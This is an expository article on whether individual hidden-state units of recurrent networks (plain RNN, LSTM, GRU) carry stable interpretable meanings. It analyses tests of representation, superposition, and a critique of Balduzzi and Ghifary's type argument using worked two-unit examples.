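# Interpreting individual hidden-state dimensions in recurrent neural networks

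## Hidden states, units and directions

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a text, one element at a time. At each time step, it combines the new input with its hidden state, a vector of numbers carried over from the previous step, to produce a new hidden state. Another set of weights, called the readout, turns the hidden state into an output, for example a probability for each possible next word.

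Each number in the hidden state is called a unit, or dimension. Researchers have looked for meaning both in whole states and in single units. The history of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 followed a small network's state through a sentence using principal component analysis, a method for finding the combinations of units that vary most. In 2015 and 2016, Andrej Karpathy, Jiwei Li and their colleagues inspected units one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Researchers still dispute whether it makes sense to inspect single units, because every update can mix all the units together, and it is not obvious why any one of them should keep the same meaning.

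### How the hidden state changes

Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, write the three standard update rules in a common notation. For the plain recurrent network the rule is

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at time $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the old hidden state, and $W$ and $U$ are matrices of learned weights. Written for a single unit $j$, the rule becomes

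$$h_t^j = \tanh\Big(\sum_k W_{jk}\, x_t^k + \sum_k U_{jk}\, h_{t-1}^k\Big)$$

The second sum mixes the units, since the new value of unit $j$ depends on the old value of every unit $k$ whose weight $U_{jk}$ is not zero. The tanh function acts elementwise, mapping each unit's total separately to a number between −1 and 1. The old value of unit $j$ enters its own update only as one term in the second sum, and the new value replaces it.

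The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + V_f c_{t-1})$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + V_i c_{t-1})$$
$$\tilde c_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1})$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + V_o c_t)$$
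$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each old cell value is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate $\tilde c_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. The four products with a $U$ matrix mix units. Every other operation on the old state is elementwise, including the $V$ terms, because the $V$ matrices are diagonal. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, write these matrices as vectors, called peephole weights, and note that some versions leave them out.

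A number in the cell state passes from step to step almost unchanged if its forget gate stays near 1 and its input gate near 0. Other cell values are not added to it, but they still influence what it keeps and takes in, because the gates and the candidate depend on $h_{t-1}$, which contains a trace of every cell value. For this reason, Balduzzi and Ghifary (2016), in *Strongly-Typed Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat the cell state as well behaved but not the LSTM as a whole.

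The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler design from 2014, has gates but no separate cell state:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}))$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

Again the $U$ products mix units, while the gating and the final interpolation are elementwise. A unit whose update gate $z_t$ is near 0 keeps its old value. However, the GRU's gates preserve the same vector that its matrices mix, whereas an LSTM preserves $c_t$ and mixes $h_t$. The GRU also uses a single gate for both forgetting and writing, while the LSTM has independent gates for them, one of the differences that *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) lists. The reset gate $r_t$ has two variants. The form above scales each old unit before the mixing, and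 the original form, $r_t \odot (U h_{t-1})$, scales the mixed total afterwards. Chung and colleagues found that both worked equally well.

Researchers use these terms loosely. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), which presents a tool for plotting hidden-state values over time, uses "hidden state" for the hidden vector, the cell vector and a single coordinate of either. A claim about "a unit of an LSTM" therefore needs to specify whether the unit belongs to the hidden vector or the cell vector. In convolutional recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every position of a grid, "unit" means one channel, repeated at every position.

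### Two units as an example

A hidden state $h$ with $n$ units is a point in $n$-dimensional space. The coordinate basis is the set of axes $e_1, \dots, e_n$, where $e_j$ has a 1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere, so the value of unit $j$ is $h \cdot e_j$. A direction $v$ defines a weighted combination of units, $h \cdot v = \sum_k v_k h^k$, and a unit is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. The order of the units is arbitrary, because the network computes the same outputs if the units are reordered and the network's weights are rearranged to match.

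A feature is a property of the input, the task or a future action that the network represents. The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They use the third but don't insist on it.

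Take a language network with two units and two features. Let $A$ be 1 when the text is inside quotation marks and 0 otherwise, and let $B$ be 1 when the subject of the sentence is plural. The network might store them as

$$h = (0.8A,\; 0.8B)$$

Both features are then axis-aligned, with one unit each. Or it might store them as

$$h = (0.4A + 0.4B,\; 0.4A - 0.4B)$$

Unit 1 now rises with either feature, so a value of 0.4 doesn't show which of the two is present. Both features can still be recovered from the two units together, because their sum is $0.8A$ and their difference is $0.8B$. Each feature therefore still corresponds to a direction, but not to a single unit.

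Unit 1 in the second code shows mixed selectivity, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues coined the term for neurons in the prefrontal cortex. Machine-learning researchers usually call such a unit polysemantic. Neuroscientists often reserve "mixed selectivity" for nonlinear cases, where the response to a combination differs from the sum of the responses to its parts. Unit 1 is linear in this sense. A unit that switched on only for plural subjects inside quotation marks would be nonlinear, although a researcher who counted that conjunction as a single feature would say the unit responds to just one feature.

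Superposition is the storage of more features than there are units, along overlapping directions. Suppose two units store three features along the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the state is $(1, 0)$. Its dot product with the first direction is 1, and with each of the others it is −½. The −½ is interference, which a nonlinearity that cuts off negative values removes. When all three features are present, the vectors add up to zero, so the state is the same as when none are present. The scheme works only if features are sparse, that is, rarely present together. Elhage and colleagues' formal criterion for superposition is that $W^\top W$ has no inverse, where the columns of the matrix $W$ are the feature directions, and this is always true for three features in two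 dimensions.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, so some units must respond to several features. Mixed selectivity can also occur without superposition. In the code with sums and differences, for example, two units represent two features, and each unit responds to both. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), units that respond to several features are a main reason to study directions rather than single neurons.

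### What "this unit represents X" can mean

Researchers use the word "represents" for claims of very different strength. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a state that carries information about something, a state that holds that information in a usable format, and a state that the system actually uses. For a unit of a recurrent network, it is useful to distinguish four tests: tracking, persistence, intervention and comparison.

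A unit tracks X when its activity varies with X. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) quantify this with information theory in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about X that the unit's value removes, $I(X;r)/H(X)$, where $r$ is the unit's value, $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information. Specificity is the share of the unit's variation that X accounts for, $I(X;r)/H(r)$. In the mixed code above, let $A$ and $B$ be independent and each true half the time. Unit 1 then takes the values 0, 0.4 and 0.8 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. It shares half a bit with $A$, so its sensitivity to $A$ is ½ and its specificity to $A$ is ⅓. It is fully specific only to the pair $(A, B)$. Both measures also depend on which other features the researcher varies. In Pohl and colleagues' example, a response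 that seems to track the ripeness of apples turns out to track their colour once the experiment includes ripe green apples.

The standard way to test what a hidden state tracks is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a feature from the state, without changing the network. A linear probe on the whole state finds a direction, while a probe on one unit just sets a threshold on that unit's value. Belinkov (2021) warns in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. One control is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which shows how much of its success is memorisation.

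Persistence also requires the same relation between the unit and X to hold at every time step. X may change, but the unit value that corresponds to "inside quotation marks" at the fifth word must also correspond to it at the fiftieth. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, describe a way to check this. They train a separate probe for each time step and test each probe on every other step, which gives a grid of accuracies. Probes that work only at their own step indicate a code that changes over time. For a single unit, the equivalent is to set a threshold at one step and use it at all the others.

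A unit can pass the first test and fail this one. Suppose we ignore the tanh in the axis-aligned code and let $U$ be the matrix that swaps the two units. Unit 1 then holds $A$ at odd steps and $B$ at even steps. A researcher who looked only at odd steps would find that unit 1 tracks $A$ perfectly. The network loses no information, and a probe that took account of the step number would recover both features at every step.

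Neither test shows that the network uses the unit. To show that, a researcher has to change the unit and check that the network's behaviour changes in the way it would if X changed. The common form of this intervention is ablation, in which the researcher sets the unit to zero or another fixed value and measures how much worse the network performs. Ablation also works on directions. In the mixed code, removing the component along $(1, 1)$ erases $A$ and leaves $B$ intact, whereas setting unit 1 to zero damages both. A drop in performance shows that a unit matters, but not what the network uses it for. A more specific test sets the unit to the value it normally has inside quotation marks while the text is outside them, and checks whether the network now predicts a closing mark.

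Showing that a unit tracks a feature does not show that changing the unit would alter the network's behaviour, or the reverse. A unit may follow quotation marks perfectly while every weight leading out of it is zero, so changing it does nothing. Another unit may stay at zero on all ordinary text but have a strong readout weight to the closing mark, so forcing its activity up makes that mark more likely. Ablating one of two identical units may also leave behaviour unchanged even though the network uses both. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) includes among its criteria that a representation must be able to misrepresent. If an apostrophe accidentally switches the quotation unit on and the network then continues as if inside a quotation, that error is better evidence for the unit's role than one more correct reading.

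One test of a unit is whether it does better than a randomly chosen direction. The test goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues applied it to image networks. They found the held-out images $x$ that maximise a unit's activation $\phi(x) \cdot e_i$, where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activation vector and $e_i$ is the basis vector for unit $i$, then repeated the search with a random vector $v$ in place of $e_i$. They pointed out that inspecting single units assumes that the units form a "distinguished basis". If an architecture gives the units this status, they are said to form a privileged basis.

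Suppose both units of a two-unit state hold the same feature, $h = (0.8A, 0.8A)$. Unit 1 tracks $A$ perfectly, can do so at every step, and may well drive the output. The same is true of almost any direction, because $h \cdot v = 0.8A(v_1 + v_2)$, which is zero only when the two weights cancel. Unit 1's success therefore doesn't depend on its being a unit. In large states, a unit commonly tracks a feature better than most directions do, but still poorly. If a feature is stored along one direction in a state of 400 uncorrelated, equally variable units, a random direction typically has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$ with the feature. A unit with a correlation of 0.2 beats nearly all random directions but is still a poor guide to the feature. If that unit was chosen as the best of 400, it should be compared with the best of 400 random directions, which would reach about 0.15.

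### No meaning, or a meaning that is hard to find

These tests make the dispute more definite. It is now about whether the units of trained recurrent networks pass them for features that people can name, and whether mixing in the update prevents this. The worry about mixing is mainly about persistence, while the suspicion that the coordinate axes are arbitrary is about comparison. An example of a unit that tracks something is not enough on its own to settle either.

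Sceptics also tend to shift between claiming that a unit has no meaning and claiming that its meaning is hard to find. Balduzzi and Ghifary, whose argument from changing bases is the best-developed case against plain recurrent updates, call the resulting features "tangled and uninterpretable" and later describe the flow of information as "hard to reason about". The claim that a unit has no meaning is much stronger, and it cannot be literally true. Given a fixed starting state, a unit's value is a function of the inputs so far, so the unit always tracks some property of them perfectly, even if it is only the property of making that function large. The claim has content only if it means that no property simple enough to state passes the tests.

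Failing to find a simple meaning for a unit does not show that it has none. Belinkov stresses that probing requires the researcher to choose the property in advance, so a unit that matches none of the tested properties may match one nobody thought of. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that a decoder may fail even when the information is present, because it is in a form the decoder cannot extract. Showing that a unit has no simple meaning requires either an argument about all candidate features or a demonstration that the features lie along directions that are not aligned with individual units. One well-tested unit with a stable meaning is enough to refute the claim that no unit can have one.

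## The argument that recurrent updates change what a unit represents

Balduzzi and Ghifary argue from the update rule alone, without examining individual trained units, that a plain recurrent network cannot keep its features consistent over time. If the argument works, it therefore applies to any feature anyone might propose. It starts from the principle of dimensional homogeneity in physics, which allows two quantities to be added only if they share a unit of measurement, so seconds cannot be added to volts. Each unit in a neural network takes the dot product of its input with a row of weights. Balduzzi and Ghifary regard this as a measurement of how similar the two are, and they apply the principle to such measurements.

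### Types and changes of basis

In this argument, the counterpart to a unit of measurement is a type. A type is a vector space with an inner product and a basis of perpendicular vectors $t_1, \dots, t_d$ of length one, so $\langle t_i, t_j \rangle$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The basis is part of the definition, so the same space with two different bases counts as two types.

The rules for types allow four kinds of operation. A function may act elementwise on a vector. Two vectors of the same type may combine entry by entry, for example by addition. An orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) may map vectors from one type to another if it maps basis vectors to basis vectors. A vector of one type may multiply a vector of another type entry by entry, as a gate does. The rules forbid adding vectors of different types. Balduzzi and Ghifary admit that the analogy with physics is loose,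 because squaring turns metres into square metres, whereas squaring every entry of a vector leaves its type unchanged.

They then apply these rules to the plain recurrent network. They write $V$ for the recurrent matrix (the $U$ of the update rules above) and drop the nonlinearity, on the grounds that the problem is already visible without it. With $z_t = W x_t$ for the contribution of the input at time $t$, the update is $h_t = V h_{t-1} + z_t$. Substituting the rule into itself gives

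$$h_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} V^{t-s} z_s$$

After three steps, for example, $h_3 = z_3 + V z_2 + V^2 z_1$, so the recurrent matrix has acted twice on the first input and not at all on the newest.

The next step uses the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix as $V = P D Q^\top$, where $P$ and $Q$ are orthogonal and $D$ is diagonal. If $q_i$ and $p_i$ are the columns of $Q$ and $P$, a pattern that lies along $q_i$ comes out along $p_i$, scaled by $d_i$. Applying the matrix twice gives

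$$V^2 = P D Q^\top P D Q^\top$$

If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, the product $Q^\top P$ inside $V^2$ cancels. Otherwise, the second application of $V$ starts in a different basis from the one where the first ended. Balduzzi and Ghifary count each $Q^\top$ and each $P$ as a move to a new type, so $V z$ ends in a second latent type and $V^2 z$ in a fourth. The sum for $h_t$ then adds vectors of different types, which they compare to adding joules to volts. They conclude that features in classical recurrent networks are "rotated across time steps", and they say the same of LSTMs and GRUs without a separate derivation.

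Balduzzi and Ghifary concede that networks with mismatched types can perform extremely well, just as "code using GOTO can be perfectly correct". GOTO is a programming command that jumps to an arbitrary line, and programmers avoid it because it makes code hard to follow. Balduzzi and Ghifary also name one exception, a symmetric recurrent matrix. In that case $V = P D P^\top$ and therefore $V^n = P D^n P^\top$, so every power uses the same basis. They do not pursue this option and instead propose "strongly-typed" networks, whose state updates are elementwise.

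They also cite findings that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, works better when applied only to the connections between layers, and that batch normalisation, which rescales activations, fails when also applied to the recurrent connections. Both results concern how hard recurrent connections are to train. As cited, neither is evidence about whether a trained unit keeps its meaning.

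### Three networks with two units

Two-unit networks are small enough to check the argument by hand. Consider the matrices

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \quad T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a single input writes the number 1 into one unit and no further input arrives. The hidden state then changes as follows.

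| Steps since writing | $R$, written to unit 1 | $S$, written to unit 1 | $T$, written to unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.40, 0.80) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0.82, 0.18) | (0.52, 0.64) |
| 3 | (0, −1) | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.52, 0.51) |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.46, 0.41) |

Balduzzi and Ghifary's description is accurate for the matrix $R$, which rotates the state by 90 degrees at each step. The stored number moves from unit 1 to unit 2, returns to unit 1 with its sign reversed, and is back in unit 1 with its original sign after four steps. Because $R^2 = -I$, any fixed weighted combination of the units that gives $a$ at one step gives $-a$ two steps later, so no such combination can track the number. If one knows how many steps have passed, one can recover the number exactly, but otherwise one can recover only its size, $\sqrt{(h^1)^2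 + (h^2)^2}$.

Rotations also occur in trained networks. A recurrent matrix rotates part of the state when it has complex eigenvalues. In a small experiment in *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), dense recurrent networks developed complex eigenvalues during training, with or without a nonlinearity. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ParaRNN*, trained plain recurrent networks on electricity-transformer temperatures and weather records. The networks' recurrent matrices had both real eigenvalues, which produce simple decay, and complex ones, which produce damped waves.

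The matrix $S$ is symmetric, so it is one of Balduzzi and Ghifary's exceptions. Without further input, the sum of the two units stays at 1, and their difference is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. With further inputs, the sum equals the total written so far to both units. The sum therefore has a stable meaning, but it corresponds to the direction $(1, 1)$ rather than to a single unit. Unit 1 alone is a poor record of what the network wrote to it. After ten steps it stands at 0.55 if the 1 went into unit 1 and at 0.45 if the 1 went into unit 2. Symmetry gives the network a stable basis, but that basis need not align with the units.

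The previous section's matrix for swapping two units is also symmetric, so it is type-preserving by Balduzzi and Ghifary's definition. A network can therefore meet their criterion while its features move between units as regularly as they do under the rotation.

The matrix $T$ fails in the other direction. Its singular bases differ: the leading input direction $q_1$ lies 72 degrees from the axis of unit 1 and the leading output direction $p_1$ lies 55 degrees from it, so each update adds a mismatch of about 17 degrees. By the type argument, its features should be incoherent. But the second row of $T$ gives

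$$h_t^2 = 0.8\, h_{t-1}^2 + z_t^2 = \sum_{s=1}^{t} 0.8^{\,t-s} z_s^2$$

where the superscript 2 on $h$ and $z$ marks the unit. Unit 2 is always a decaying sum of its own inputs, whatever unit 1 does. Unit 1 mixes the two input streams, but the combination $3h^1 - 4h^2$ halves at every step and is also easy to track. Differing singular bases do not imply that a unit has lost its meaning, and shared ones do not imply that it has kept it.

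In a linear network, unit $j$ evolves independently of the others exactly when every off-diagonal weight in row $j$ of $V$ is zero. More generally, the projection $w \cdot h_t$ onto a direction $w$ evolves independently of the rest of the hidden state when $V^\top w = \lambda w$ for some number $\lambda$, because then $w \cdot h_t = \lambda\,(w \cdot h_{t-1}) + w \cdot z_t$. Neither condition involves the singular value decomposition.

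### Where the premises fail

An anonymous reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2016, noticed part of the problem before publication. The reviewer asked why the vector that comes out of $V$ should have a different type from the hidden state that went in. The reviewer pointed out that the update maps the state space to itself and that the network applies the same output layer at every time step, so all the states must lie in that layer's domain. The reviewer called this the "main motivational crux of the paper".

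Balduzzi and Ghifary's notation supports the reviewer. When they decompose an ordinary feedforward layer as $P D Q^\top$, they label the result of applying the final $P$ with the type of the layer's output. When they decompose $V$, they label the result of the same operation with a new latent type, although the output of $V$ is again a hidden state in the same unit coordinates as $z_t$. The terms $V^{t-s} z_s$ are all lists of the same $n$ coordinates, so adding them is valid whatever bases are used to factor $V$.

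Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, built a trained language model on the kind of sum that the type argument calls incoherent. Their network has no nonlinearity in its state update. Each possible input character $x$ has its own matrix and bias, so that $h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}$. Unrolling this rule and applying the readout matrix $W_{ro}$ gives the contribution of the character at time $s$ to the prediction at time $t$:

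$$\kappa_s^t = W_{ro} \Big( \prod_{s'=s+1}^{t} W_{x_{s'}} \Big) b_{x_s}$$

The scores for the next character are the sum of these contributions plus a constant. In one example the network has read "annual reve". The contributions from "reve" alone favour an "r", as in "reverse". Adding the contributions from "annual" changes the prediction to "n", as in "revenue". Older contributions have passed through more matrices than newer ones, and through different ones, but the readout converts them all to the same scale. At its largest size on this task, the network reached 1.58 bits per character, against 1.59 for an LSTM with the same number of parameters. The network's sums are exact and have a clear interpretation, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to joules and volts.

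A stored number can still move when the readout is shared across steps. Under $R$, a fixed readout returns $a$ for an item at one step and $-a$ for the same item two steps later. The reviewer's objection refutes the claim that the addition is meaningless, but not the claim that features move.

A physical example also counts against the argument. Another ICML reviewer suggested a system of springs and masses, whose state consists of positions and velocities. The matrix that advances this state mixes metres with metres per second, but its entries have units that make the terms in each sum compatible. If a mass on a frictionless spring oscillates at 1 radian per second, then after a quarter of a cycle its new position is its old velocity times one second, and its new velocity is minus its old position divided by one second. Numerically, this is a 90-degree rotation, like $R$ but in the opposite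 direction. An initial displacement turns entirely into velocity and then back into displacement, yet the first coordinate is a position in metres at every step.

*Dimensional Analysis of Matrices* (Palanthandalam-Madapusi, Bernstein and Venugopal, 2007) proves a general result about linear systems of the form $\dot{x} = A x$, and studies one with two masses, springs and dampers. The matrix $e^{At}$ advances such a system by a time $t$. For every value of $t$, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of this matrix has the units of measurement of $x_i$ divided by those of $x_j$. The powers of a one-step matrix advance the system by longer times, so their corresponding entries have the same units of measurement, and sums of the powers are well defined.

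Balduzzi and Ghifary cite Hart's *Multidimensional Analysis* (1995) for the principle of dimensional homogeneity. Hart describes some matrices that cannot be squared because their units of measurement conflict, some that can be squared but not added to their squares, and some whose powers all have the same units. A recurrent matrix belongs to the last group because it maps one hidden state to another. Hart also warns that the singular value decomposition is undefined for arbitrary arrays of physical quantities.

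This warning is needed because singular vectors depend on how each variable is scaled, which is a deeper weakness of the argument. Singular vectors are defined using lengths and angles, and computing the length of a position-and-velocity vector means adding a squared position to a squared velocity. This requires a conversion factor, and a different factor gives different singular vectors. Rescaling a hidden unit in a linear network has the same effect. If we divide unit 1 of the network with matrix $T$ by ten and adjust its input and readout weights to compensate, the network stores the same information and computes exactly the same outputs, but the 0.4 in its recurrent matrix becomes 0.04 and the mismatch between the singular bases falls from 17 degrees to less than 2.

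Eigenvectors are a better tool for repeated updates. If $V$ has a full set of them, then $V = E \Lambda E^{-1}$, with the eigenvectors as the columns of $E$ and the eigenvalues in the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, and

$$V^n = E \Lambda^n E^{-1}$$

The inner factors cancel at every step, as they do for a symmetric matrix in the singular value decomposition, so the bases stay the same however many updates the network makes. For the remaining cases, *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) notes that an arbitrarily small change to the entries of any square matrix is enough to give it a full set of eigenvectors, possibly complex. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) writes out the resulting equivalence between a dense linear network and an elementwise one with state $\tilde h_t = \Lambda \tilde h_{t-1} + E^{-1} z_t$, followed by the fixed change of coordinates $h_t = E \tilde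 h_t$.

A pair of complex eigenvalues $r e^{\pm i\theta}$ corresponds to a plane in the state space. At each step, in suitable coordinates, the network shrinks the contents of this plane by a factor $r$ and rotates them by an angle $\theta$, while the plane itself stays the same. Cai and colleagues prove that, after a change of basis, blocks of two units are enough to approximate any recurrent matrix of rank at least two as closely as desired. Single units with real weights are not enough, because the eigenvalues of $R$ are $\pm i$ and small changes to the matrix cannot make them real. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* overstates the restriction when it says that real elementwise recurrence implicitly assumes a symmetric matrix, since $T$ is not symmetric but has real eigenvalues, 0.5 and 0.8.

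The eigenvector objection defends the stability of features better than that of individual units. Eigenvectors usually do not line up with the coordinate axes, so a dense linear network has stable planes and directions, but there is no particular reason to expect its individual units to be stable. When two eigenvectors are nearly parallel, separating their contents also requires large weights of opposite sign, which amplify any noise in the state.

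Balduzzi and Ghifary's derivation also treats $V$ as an arbitrary matrix, but training selects it. Suppose a network has to output a stored feature at an unpredictable later time through a fixed linear readout $w$. Its error is low only if $w \cdot V^n z$ stays close to the right value for every relevant delay $n$. The rotation $R$ does not meet this condition after two steps, so training would move the weights away from it. If the task requires periodic output, the same rotation may be a good solution.

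Foerster and colleagues trained a 35-unit version of their network to count the nesting depth of two kinds of brackets, up to five levels each. The network had to output the depth at the previous step, so it needed a memory. After a change of basis, they could identify the whole algorithm. One group of coordinates stored the current depths. The matrix for an opening square bracket increased the square-bracket count by one and left the round-bracket count unchanged. Another part of the matrix copied the current counts to the output with a one-step delay. Eleven of the 35 dimensions had no noticeable effect. Training had produced stable features with exact roles, but they could be interpreted only in the new basis.

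*Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) reports a similar pattern in networks that learned to repeat a sequence of inputs. The stored variables overlap in these networks' units, but a suitable change of basis separates them. Both results count against the claim that mixing destroys meaning, but they don't make single units easier to interpret.

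The remaining premise is that the nonlinearity can be left out, but putting tanh back changes all three examples. Under $S$, the state $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0.72, 0.10)$, so the sum is no longer constant. Under $R$, the stored number still moves from unit to unit but shrinks in magnitude at each step, so the state becomes $(0, 0.76)$ and then $(-0.64, 0)$. Under $T$, unit 2 still depends only on its own past and its own inputs, but it is no longer a simple decaying sum.

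Because the derivation omits the nonlinearity, it cannot settle what the units of an ordinary recurrent network mean, and the omission weakens the objections too. In a nonlinear network, the hidden state does not split into one term per input, because the effect of each input depends on the current state. The eigenvectors of $V$ are also somewhat less informative. A small change to the state is multiplied at step $t$ by $\mathrm{diag}(\sigma'_t)\,V$, where $\sigma'_t$ holds the slopes of the nonlinearity. These slopes vary with the input, so successive steps need not share eigenvectors even though they share $V$. The units of a linear network look arbitrary because we are free to choose another basis. A nonlinear network lacks this freedom because, as Foerster and colleagues point out, an elementwise nonlinearity acts differently in different bases.

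### What is left of the argument

The phrase "rotated across time steps" runs together a stored item and the unit that holds it. For a single unit $j$ of a linear network that starts from zero, the unrolled sum is

$$h_t^j = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \sum_k (V^\tau)_{jk}\, z_{t-\tau}^k$$

The weights depend on the delay $\tau$, not on the time $t$. Unit $j$ therefore applies the same formula to the recent past at every step, even though each item moves between units as it ages. Under $R$, for example, if all inputs go to unit 1, that unit always equals $z_t - z_{t-2} + z_{t-4} - \dots$.

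Sometimes that definition is very simple. In a delay line with the recurrent matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and inputs only to unit 1, that unit holds the current input and unit 2 holds the previous one. Every stored item moves at every step, and the leading singular directions are a full 90 degrees apart, yet both units have meanings that fit in a few words. *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2023) describes a network that works on this principle at a larger scale. Inputs travel across its hidden state as waves, much as they would through a register, and the position of a wave makes it possible to decode both which channel an input came from and when it arrived. In a network like this, the movement that Balduzzi and Ghifary regard as a defect records the age of each item.

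This argument justifies a more careful persistence test. The test must vary both the delay since the relevant input and the position in the sequence, because a test at a single delay would not detect the rotation.

The argument also gives a reason to doubt that the units of a dense linear network have simple meanings. In terms of eigenvectors, the weight that unit $j$ gives to input $k$ after a delay $\tau$ is

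$$(V^\tau)_{jk} = \sum_i E_{ji}\, \lambda_i^\tau\, (E^{-1})_{ik}$$

In a network with 400 units, this is a sum of up to 400 decays and damped waves for each pair of unit and input. Most of the terms may be negligible in a trained network, but the update rule alone does not guarantee this. The unit has a fixed meaning, but that meaning may be too complicated to state, which is the weaker of the sceptics' two claims.

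Later objections to mixing rest on this weaker claim. In *Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)*, Li, Li and colleagues (2018) object that the recurrent connection "entangles all the neurons", so plotting one neuron's output does not reveal its function unless the others are considered too. They propose an elementwise recurrence instead. However, they show that, without a nonlinearity, an elementwise layer followed by a fixed mixing layer can reproduce any recurrent network whose matrix has a full set of real eigenvectors. A linear network with entangled neurons can therefore be the same network as one with independent neurons, written in different coordinates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such theorem for nonlinear networks. Cai and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to large, dense recurrent matrices with nonlinear activations, and propose small groups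 of units that mix only among themselves. Neither proposal assumes that a recurrent network adds incompatible quantities.

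## Whether the coordinate axes are special

A researcher who inspects a single unit is choosing one coordinate axis from all the directions in the state space. Whether the architecture justifies this choice depends on the network's symmetries, which are the changes of basis that leave its outputs the same for every input once the weights are adjusted to match. If every change of basis is a symmetry, the network has countless equivalents whose units are mixtures of its own, and its behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of units over another. Equivalent networks all have the same units, only in a different order, if reorderings are the only symmetries.

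### Linear networks

A linear recurrent network with readout matrix $C$ has the update $h_t = V h_{t-1} + W x_t$ and the output $y_t = C h_t$. Take any invertible matrix $T$ and describe the state by a new vector $\tilde h$, where $h = T \tilde h$. Substituting this into both equations gives

$$\tilde h_t = (T^{-1} V T)\,\tilde h_{t-1} + (T^{-1} W)\,x_t, \qquad y_t = (C T)\,\tilde h_t$$

Changing the basis of a linear network's hidden state, and adjusting the weights to match, gives another linear network with different units but the same outputs. Foerster and colleagues changed the basis of their bracket-counting network in this way to make its algorithm readable.

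Whether units mix also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we take the sum and the difference of the two units as new units, the symmetric matrix $S$ from the previous section becomes diagonal, so the new units never mix.

Applying an invertible matrix $T$ to a linear network's hidden state, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves its outputs unchanged. Albertini and Sontag cite the classical converse in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*. If two linear networks start from zero and always give the same outputs, then some invertible $T$ turns one into the other. The only exceptions are degenerate networks, in which the inputs cannot reach part of the state or part of the state cannot affect the outputs. The units of a linear network are therefore an arbitrary choice of coordinates, and the state updates of modern linear state-space models have much of the same freedom.

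### What tanh changes

The same substitution in the plain recurrent network $h_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$ gives

$$\tilde h_t = T^{-1}\tanh\big(T(\tilde U \tilde h_{t-1} + \tilde W x_t)\big)$$

with $\tilde U = T^{-1} U T$ and $\tilde W = T^{-1} W$. The result is a plain recurrent network again only if the two outer matrices cancel, which requires $\tanh(Tv) = T\tanh(v)$ for every vector $v$ that can occur.

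A rotation by 45 degrees fails this condition. Applying tanh directly to the vector $(2, 0)$ gives $(0.964, 0)$. If we rotate first, the vector becomes $(1.414, 1.414)$, tanh turns it into $(0.888, 0.888)$, and rotating back gives $(1.256, 0)$. The results differ because tanh shrinks large values by a greater proportion than small ones, and the rotation splits one large value into two smaller ones.

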